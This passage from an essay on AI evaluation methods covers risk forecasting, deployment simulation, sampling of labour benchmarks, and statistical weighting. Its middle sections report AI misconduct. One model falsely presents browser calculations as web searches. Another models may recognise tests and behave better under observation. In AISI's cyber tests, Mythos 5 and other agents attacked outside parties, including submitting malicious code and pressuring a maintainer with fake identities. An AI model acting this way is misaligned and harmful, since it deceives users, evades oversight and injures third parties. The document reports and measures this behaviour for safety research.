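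Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, including samples of only 100, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

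They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different job instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instruction in the sample had yet made the misaligned choice the more likely one.

The largest extrapolation in these experiments was a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far. The fit depends on ten queries, so an unlucky sample can change it a lot. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the sample and that users don't adapt to the model's answers, though attackers do. A language model wrote the chemistry and biology queries to elicit harmful information,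 so those forecasts are about large numbers of attacks rather than ordinary use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines similar forecasts with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk. It reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). But it used 30% of the queries to predict the other 70%, so the forecast covered only 2.3 times as many queries as the sample. This is a much easier test than those of Jones and colleagues.

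### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested new models on a sample of ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate their forecasts had been. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

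They compared this method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This is close to a direct comparison of unselected and selected tests. In 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the Challenging Prompts in seven, about as many as guessing would. Thirteen cases are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the Challenging Prompts' poor result is unsurprising for a test made of older models' failures.

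Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

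Assuming that rates would not change was a strong baseline. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, the simulation was more accurate in 8. Developers most need a forecast for those 11 categories, but they can't identify them beforehand.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave unusually well as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify conversations that came from tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests.

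Like any method based on random sampling, this one has trouble detecting rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million (the chance of missing it is about 90%). They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the extra weight. The sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, where failures may be more or less common.

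Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private data, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but identified the safer of two models only 64% of the time.

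### From one incident to a measured rate

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

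Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. That is a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval 11% to 35%). The attack on the software project happened in one run, or 2% (under 0.1% to about 12%). Both intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

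AISI followed up in October with much larger experiments, in which a program simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and ran 225 continuations for each of ten models. The models continued the attack in 42% of these runs. When given all 16 pieces of information, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, but it did so in only 3 of 25 when the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack.

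The restarts show that the attack was repeatable, but they begin at a moment chosen because an attack followed it. The attack rate in fresh runs is the chance of reaching such a moment multiplied by the chance of attacking from there. If Mythos 5 reached such a moment in one of 43 fresh runs and then always attacked, the overall rate would be only about 2%.

To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers created 100 other simulated challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as long runs often do. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test:

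| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

With this many runs, chance can't explain the large differences, but it could explain small ones, such as the gap between Astra's 32% and the 29.2% reported in September by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

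Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

Some models also suspected they were being tested. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the challenge might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often, so their lower rates may partly reflect better detection of tests rather than better behaviour. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, which makes it hard to know whether it would attack as often on the real internet.

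Mythos 5's 60% rate applies to difficult cybersecurity challenges that resemble the original incident, with the safety filters off. Estimating how often agents do such things in everyday work would require a random sample of that work. Williams and colleagues have shown that this may be feasible. They used roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to develop replays in which another model imitated the tools' responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from replayed ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But even 120,000 replays would probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in a million sessions.

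## Estimating capability from tasks not chosen for failure

Williams and colleagues could forecast how often a model would misbehave because OpenAI keeps a record of conversations, and they drew from it at random. The same design can estimate how often a model succeeds. A company that wants to know how well a model would answer its customers' emails could test it in five steps:

1. Name the target distribution. Here it is the emails the company will receive next year.
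2. List its members. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. The company has an archive of last year's 80,000 emails, which leaves out phone calls and questions about products it hasn't launched yet.
3. Draw from the list by a rule fixed beforehand. A program picks 400 emails at random.
4. Grade everything drawn, including the emails where the model timed out or refused to answer.
5. Report the uncertainty. If 340 of the 400 replies are good, the success rate is 85%, give or take 3.5 points.

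Gigerenzer and colleagues did much the same in psychology when they drew German cities from a complete list instead of writing quiz questions.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the graders can't agree on 40 of the 400 replies and the company drops them. If 306 of the other 360 are good, the rate for those 360 is still 85%. But the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 76.5% to 86.5%, and drawing more emails wouldn't narrow that range.

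Drawing tasks at random also makes it harder for developers to train for a test. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, treat testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer gains nothing by improving on other tasks if the evaluator publishes a fixed list. But if the evaluator secretly draws a task after the developer has chosen a model, the developer does best by improving on every task that might be drawn.

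A single task gives a very noisy score. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also lets the developer learn more about what the evaluator tends to ask. In one model, the loss in real-world performance from this learning is at most 4B × m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed, N is the number of possible tasks, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. The loss can't exceed B, so this bound is uninformative once m passes a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed per round, that happens in the seventh round. The result supports adding new kinds of task regularly, but it doesn't show how quickly a real developer would learn.

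### Sampling work by occupation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses US economic statistics to choose which occupations to cover. It takes the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of GDP and, within these, the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker.

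The main results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation compares the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

No step in this process dropped a task because a model had passed or failed it. The closest step was an automatic screen, which flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those needing only five minutes of work, but the experts could overrule it.

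Only the choice of occupations followed a fixed rule. Within each occupation, the experts decided which parts of their work to submit, so nobody can calculate a task's inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the test. The experts rated the tasks as highly representative, but most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. Each occupation also counts equally, however many people work in it.

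Tasks also had to be self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on private data, specialised company software or conversations with coworkers, and graders judged 89% of the tasks well specified. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 had to work out more of the context itself and did worse. Detailed instructions therefore probably make models look better than they would in an office.

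At the launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores of this size on 220 tasks have a margin of error of about 5 points from the choice of tasks alone.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* covers newer models. It uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with each other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to that model's about 82% of the time, but this doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 matches a professional.

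These ratings also depend on how much work a model does on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the test, although Astra did better on several other tests. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from individual projects instead of national statistics. They took the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing site, ruled out 21, and advertised for freelancers in the rest. They bought past projects from 358 freelancers for an average of $41 per project. The final test has 240 projects, such as animating an advertisement or designing a ring. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

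The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from July 2026. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so we can estimate them:

| Model | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
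|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5% to 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| Manus, the best agent at launch in 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |

Fable 5's lead over Manus is too large to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

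The newer models also had up to 24 hours per project instead of one, and a second agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and the other two had $50. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software, so most of the rise probably comes from the models.

Unlike GDPval, the Remote Labor Index excluded some work because models were good at it. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many such projects, which they thought "would not provide much information". They did not drop individual projects from other categories for this reason. If the excluded categories were added back and made up 10% of the index, and Fable 5 succeeded at 60% of that work, its automation rate would rise from 15.8% to about 20%.

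Other exclusions made the projects possible to grade. Reviewers had to be able to view the results in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming, and the work couldn't require talking to the client, which ruled out tutoring. Models are probably better than average at back-end programming and worse at dealing with clients, so the effects of these exclusions may partly cancel out.

The later checks also removed projects, reducing an initial 550 to 240. Fable 5's rate on the full collection would be 7% if it completed none of the 310 removed projects, and 35% if it completed half of them. Some of the 310 were too incomplete for any freelancer to do from the materials supplied, but the range is still much wider than the interval in the table.

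Freelancers could also choose which projects to sell. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the task writers may have had too little incentive to supply realistic tasks. A freelancer might pick work they are proud of, which would set a high standard for the AI, or work that is easy to package and explain, which would make the task easier for the AI. Experts have the same freedom in GDPval and in First Proof, a set of mathematics questions from researchers' own work.

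The human comparison is also selective, because it includes only projects that freelancers finished successfully. The automation rate therefore compares all of an AI's attempts with only the freelancers' successes. Another freelancer given the same 240 projects would probably also score below 100%.

Even a fair sample can give a bad estimate if the grading is wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what human graders gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice how crude it was.

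### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, although neither test dropped individual tasks because models could do them. GDPval is mostly research and writing, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. The Remote Labor Index is mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia work, and its projects take 29 hours on average. The two tests' graders also answer slightly different questions.

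A business can't use either figure without knowing what its own work looks like. If 90% of its tasks resembled GDPval's and 10% resembled the Remote Labor Index's, GPT-5.5 would succeed on about 77% of them. With an even split, it would succeed on about 46%.

Realistic tasks can also be selected for difficulty. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a test for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks from their fields, and language models then helped make the tasks harder. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. It isn't clear how far these changes moved the tasks from normal office work, so this score is harder to interpret than one from GDPval.

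The 2026 Agents' Last Exam divides its professional tasks into three tiers: Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, GPT-5.5 led in June with a pass rate of 24.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 22.0%. GPT-5.5's pass rate ranged from 21.1% to 24.0% depending on the software that ran it, so differences in software may explain most of the gap between the two models.

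On the hardest tier, most systems scored 0.0%. This score is informative if professionals put tasks in that tier because people find the work hard, but much less informative if the organisers put them there because agents had failed them. Sorting tasks by agent failure wouldn't bias the overall pass rate, but discarding tasks that agents had passed would.

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

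METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability as a length of time. Its 2025 study used 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. Skilled people did the tasks against a clock, and METR took the typical time of those who succeeded as a task's length. Models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a logistic curve to their results, which we can write as:

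P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If b is 0.5, the horizon is still one hour, but the model reaches 80% only on tasks that take people less than four minutes. Two models with the same horizon can differ a lot in how reliably they do short tasks.

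In March 2025, METR estimated the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes, a figure now far out of date, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's approach needs tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail. If a model passed 16 of 20 tasks that take people 15 minutes, and the test makers dropped those 16 as too easy, the model would appear to fail every task of that length, and its estimated time horizon would be much too short. METR criticised benchmarks that select tasks because models struggle with them. Its own tasks had to be self-contained and possible to score automatically.

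METR's tasks still aren't a random sample of software work, because nobody has a list of all software jobs to draw from. Using only successful human attempts also makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would need the most time are the most likely to give up. This lowers the estimated horizon of a model that can do those tasks.

The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't hold for the Remote Labor Index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In the formula, b is then close to zero or negative, so no meaningful horizon exists. Models still fail at some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but take only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily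 worse on longer ones. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a design project a model can handle.

### Samples of real user requests

Unlike the makers of these tests, a company that runs a chatbot has a nearly complete list of the tasks people gave its model. It can draw requests at random, each with a known chance of inclusion, without checking whether a model succeeded.

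Grading the answers is harder, because most requests have no official answer. If graders keep only the requests they can check, mathematics and programming will take up too much of the sample, and personal advice too little.

The larger problem is that users bring tasks they expect the model to handle. Suppose a group of users has 100 tasks a week, and the model could do 50 of them. They ask for help with 45 of those 50 but only 15 of the other 50. The model succeeds on 45 of 60 requests, or 75%, although it could do only half of their tasks.

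This can also hide progress. Suppose a better model can do 70 of the 100 tasks. Its users trust it more, so they bring it 65 of the 70 tasks it can do and 25 of the 30 it can't. Its success rate is 65 out of 90, or 72%, slightly lower than the old model's. To compare the two models, a company should give both the same requests.

Some users do the opposite and ask questions they expect a chatbot to get wrong. Others repeat a request until it works, which adds failures to the record. LMArena is a public site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its visitors aren't typical AI users either, and Truong and colleagues note that its rankings are vulnerable to participants' biases.

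Benchmark makers sometimes filter user requests further. Arena-Hard, from 2024, has 500 prompts from a much larger collection on LMArena's predecessor. A language model rated the prompts for qualities such as complexity, and the makers favoured those with high ratings. This selection doesn't depend on how well models answered the prompts, but the score measures performance on demanding requests rather than typical ones.

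### Hand-picked and random legal tasks

*Confidently Wrong* (July 2026) shows what can happen to a result when researchers repeat a test on randomly drawn tasks. In it, Simpson, Kozak and Doake compared a product made by their company, Aethis, with language models that answered legal questions directly. In the Aethis product, a language model extracts the relevant facts from a case, and a conventional program then applies the legal rule to them.

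The questions came from LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks, each containing many questions. Simpson and colleagues first picked three tasks that suited their product because the rules have several parts that must be combined, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. They then had a program draw six more at random from the 153 tasks they had not already used, and recorded the choice before reading the task descriptions. Pooling the questions in each group gives these results:

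| | Three hand-picked tasks (99 questions) | Six random tasks (850 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Aethis's product | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Lead over Sonnet 4.6 | 21 points | 1 point |
| Lead over Opus 4.7 | 8 points | 1.5 points |

On the random tasks, neither lead was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the lead over Opus 4.7 came close (p = 0.053). The product's accuracy hardly changed. Its leads shrank mainly because the Claude models did much better on tasks that weren't chosen to be hard for them.

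The product also beat GPT-5.4 by 35 points on the random tasks, but mostly because of the prompt. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt included worked examples. Removing the examples raised its accuracy from 54% to 93% on the half of that task used for the comparison.

Factors other than selection could also explain the smaller leads. For the hand-picked tasks, the researchers refined the product's instructions using all the test questions, including those in the final comparison. For the random tasks, they kept the final questions separate. Most of the random tasks also require classifying a single clause, which doesn't use the product's main strength. The original result may well be right for rules with several parts, but it is weak evidence about performance on LegalBench as a whole.

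The random sample has 850 questions, but they come from only six tasks, and one task supplies 347 of them. For a claim about all of LegalBench, the sample size is six. If each task counts equally, the lead over Sonnet 4.6 is 0.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size.

### Whether an average is worth having

Critics can object that no natural distribution of tasks exists. Evaluators have to choose whether to weight tasks by wages, hours, number of requests or importance, and each choice gives a different score. Once people have AI, they also stop doing some tasks, start doing others, and divide their projects differently, so last year's task list may describe work that no longer exists.

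This is a good argument against claims such as "AI can do 16% of remote work". Brand and Burnham say that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both cover far less than their names suggest. The argument is much weaker against a narrower claim, such as that Fable 5 matched freelancers on 38 of 240 projects chosen by published rules. Other researchers can check the rules, restore the missing writing projects, or count the categories differently and see whether the conclusion changes. Tests made of tasks chosen because AI failed them have the same problem, because their scores are also averages over some set of tasks, and usually nobody can say what that set represents.

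Averages can also hide rare but serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to judge the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 won 39% of all comparisons, so at most 61% were losses, and at most about 1.8% of all its work was rated catastrophic.

The same study estimated how much money GPT-5 could save, but left out the cost of such mistakes. A task cost $361 on average when a professional did it alone. It cost about $55 less when GPT-5 tried first and a professional checked the result, redoing it if necessary. Suppose 1.8% of GPT-5's work is catastrophic and the professional misses one such case in ten. Then 0.18% of tasks end in disaster, and the savings disappear if a disaster costs more than about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more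 than that. A full comparison would also have to include how often professionals working alone make catastrophic mistakes.

An average is the right figure when mistakes are about equally serious and somebody can catch them. A shop deciding whether a model should draft its product descriptions needs to know how many drafts its staff would have to rewrite. An economist forecasting the effect of AI on freelance work needs success rates on ordinary projects and would learn little from a list of spectacular failures.

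A search for the worst case is more useful than a random sample when a single failure would be very harmful or impossible to undo, or when an opponent chooses the inputs. A bank that lets an AI agent transfer money should care more about whether a thief can find a request that empties an account than about the agent's success rate on ordinary requests. A random sample would probably not contain such a request.

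Some decisions need both a random sample of cases and a deliberate search for failures. A hospital considering a model that sorts patients by urgency needs to measure the model's accuracy on a random sample of past patients to find out whether it does better than the current staff. It also needs doctors to search for the kinds of emergency the model misses, so that those patients go straight to a person.

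## Correcting a selected test with weights and item models

A test made up mostly of hard questions can still give a good estimate of a model's accuracy on ordinary ones if its makers know how likely each question was to be included. They can then weight each answer by the number of questions it represents in the original pool. If some questions had no chance of being included, the makers have to rely on assumptions about which questions are hard for which models.

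### Weighting answers by the chance of inclusion

Suppose a filter model answers a pool of 10,000 questions and fails 2,000 of them. The test makers draw 500 questions at random from those 2,000 and 100 from the other 8,000. The inclusion probability is 500/2,000, or 0.25, for each failed question and 100/8,000, or 0.0125, for each of the others. A new model then gets 30% of the 500 right and 95% of the 100.

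Let N be the size of the pool, π_i the inclusion probability of question i, and y_i the new model's result, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then, summing over the questions in the test:

estimated pool accuracy = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i

Each right answer counts as 4 questions (1/0.25) if the filter model failed the question, and as 80 (1/0.0125) if the filter model answered it correctly. The new model's 150 right answers in the first group and 95 in the second therefore represent 600 + 7,600 = 8,200 questions, or 82% of the pool.

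| How the score is calculated | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted by inclusion probability | 82% |
| Plain average of all 600 answers | 41% |
| Only the questions the filter model failed | 30% |

This is called inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is right on average because a question that would appear in one test out of 80 counts 80 times when it does appear, though the estimate from a single draw can be off. The method requires no assumptions about what makes a question hard or how similar the new model is to the filter model. Unlike the M-GATE check, weighting corrects the level of the scores as well as the comparison between models. It also reduces the influence of wrong answer keys to their share of the pool.

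The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The 82% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while 600 questions drawn at random from the whole pool would give 1.5. Most of the error comes from the easier questions, since each wrong answer among those 100 lowers the estimate by 0.8 points. The estimate is most precise when the number of questions drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Here that means about 207 of the failed questions and 393 of the others, for a standard error of about 1 point. The test makers can't know the new model's results beforehand, but even a rough guess at them would give a better split than 500 and 100.

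Weighting can't estimate accuracy on the whole pool if some questions had an inclusion probability of zero. If the test contained only questions the filter model had failed, the new model's 30% would measure its accuracy on only a fifth of the pool, and its accuracy on the whole pool could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Humanity's Last Exam has this problem because, of about 70,000 attempts, only the 13,000 or so that the filter models failed could enter. Even if the finished exam were a random sample of those 13,000, a score of 61% on it would be compatible with anything from 11% to 93% on all the attempts.

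Unlogged attempts, such as the prompts that Davis and Marcus discarded before testing GPT-3, are just as damaging, because then nobody knows N, the total number of attempts. A complete log solves only part of the problem when people write questions while watching a model's answers. Weighting the log of Adversarial NLI would show how well a model does on everything people wrote while trying to fool BERT or RoBERTa, but that is an unusual collection of sentences, and weighting can't make it resemble the target distribution.

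### Choosing informative questions on purpose

The same idea lets testers choose questions deliberately when grading is expensive. In some sciences, finding the right answer to one question can take weeks of laboratory work. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed spending that effort where the tested model is most likely to be wrong:

1. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the right answer to every question in the pool.
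2. The tester uses these predictions to estimate how large the tested model's error on each question will be, and draws a question at random, favouring those with large expected errors.
3. An expert supplies the right answer to that question.
4. The tester can retrain the surrogate on the new answer, then repeats steps 1 to 3 until the budget runs out.
5. The tester averages the errors, giving the question from draw m a weight v_m.

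The weight is:

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

Here M is the total number of draws, and q_m is the probability of picking that question on draw m. If every remaining question is equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If a question has twice that chance of being picked and M is small compared with N, its weight is about a half.

In theory, one question could be enough to estimate a model's error rate. If a tester knew which 1,000 of 10,000 questions the model fails, and drew one of them at random, its weight would be 0.1 and the estimated error rate would be exactly 10%. A tester who knew that much would not need a test, and in practice the reduction in the number of questions depends on how well the surrogate predicts the errors.

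Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers with about a quarter as many labelled pictures as random sampling needed for the same precision on two datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the chosen pictures made a classifier look worse than it was. They found that the surrogate model that chooses the pictures should differ from the model being tested. In one experiment, choosing pictures by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing at random, probably because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong.

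The savings for language models have been smaller. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation the method needs by showing the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. A model with 7 billion parameters worked well as a surrogate for one with 70 billion. The typical squared error fell by 32%, about as much as it would from labelling 1.5 times as many randomly chosen items.

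Their method failed in one case, when they used the 70-billion-parameter model as the surrogate for itself on a set of film reviews, because some of the reviews had wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews whose official labels the model rated least likely, 75% were mislabeled, and removing such reviews solved the problem. A method that selects a model's likely mistakes will also tend to select mistakes in the answer key, much as a filter does.

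The weights can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose a tester makes 100 draws from a large pool, and the surrogate gives one question only a tenth of the usual chance of selection because the model seems unlikely to fail it. If the tester draws that question and the model fails, the failure adds 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate instead of 1. More often the tester draws no such question, and the estimate is too low. Kossen and colleagues limit this problem by giving every question a minimum chance of selection.

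*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this instability cancelled the benefit when models write out their answers, so the method did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks tested. The researchers instead used a method close to the worked case above. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers vary. They draw at random within each group, taking more from large groups and from those with inconsistent answers, and weight the results by inclusion probability. All questions in a group share the same weight, so a single answer can't dominate the result as easily.

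This saved between 15% and 28% of the labels, and 23% on average. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, measuring GPT-5.4 took 22 labels to match the precision of 30 random ones. Better guesses about where to draw the labels would hardly help. On one benchmark the method cut the squared error by 16% on average, and dividing the labels using the tested model's true results would have cut it by 17%. Saving a quarter of the labels is worthwhile when an expert needs several hours to check each answer, but for most tests a plain random sample is simpler and nearly as good.

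*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) proposes averaging the errors that the surrogate predicts for the whole pool, instead of using weights. The estimate then depends much more on the surrogate's accuracy. Berrada and colleagues found that this method usually did worse than weighting when the surrogate used little compute.

### Estimating rare failures with a failure predictor

The reduction in testing is much larger for rare failures, because random tests almost never find one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied two simulated agents, one driving a car around a track and the other trying to keep a humanoid body standing. The humanoid typically fell only once in 110,000 runs.

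The researchers trained a program to predict an agent's chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the program on data from earlier versions of the same agents, which had failed more often during training.

To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate how often it fails, they used importance sampling, which draws risky cases more often than they really occur and gives them less weight. The best rule is to scale up the chance of drawing each case in proportion to the square root of its failure chance. For example, a track with 100 times the usual risk is drawn 10 times as often, and a crash on it counts a tenth as much.

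| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Random runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median of five agents, and the last two give the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues report reductions by factors of 198 and 3,100 for finding a failure, but only 14 and 34 for estimating the rate. The reductions are smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first weakness it finds.

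The estimate is unbiased only if every case that can fail has some chance of selection. If the predictor assigns almost no probability to a type of crash, the tester will usually miss it and underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the number of tests. The predictor also has to learn from models that fail in related ways, so it may miss failures that appear only in a more capable successor.

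Importance sampling needs a known distribution of cases to draw from. A simulator supplies one, and a company's record of conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used, can too. Unlike the rare-behaviour forecasts of Jones and colleagues, importance sampling can only find failures that occur in the cases tested.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Weighting recovers a model's accuracy on a pool, but it can't compare models that took tests from different pools. Psychologists and educators faced a similar problem with students who sat different exams, and developed item response theory to solve it. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is:

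P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here A is the test-taker's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and s is the slope, or how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, that chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when ability is two units above.

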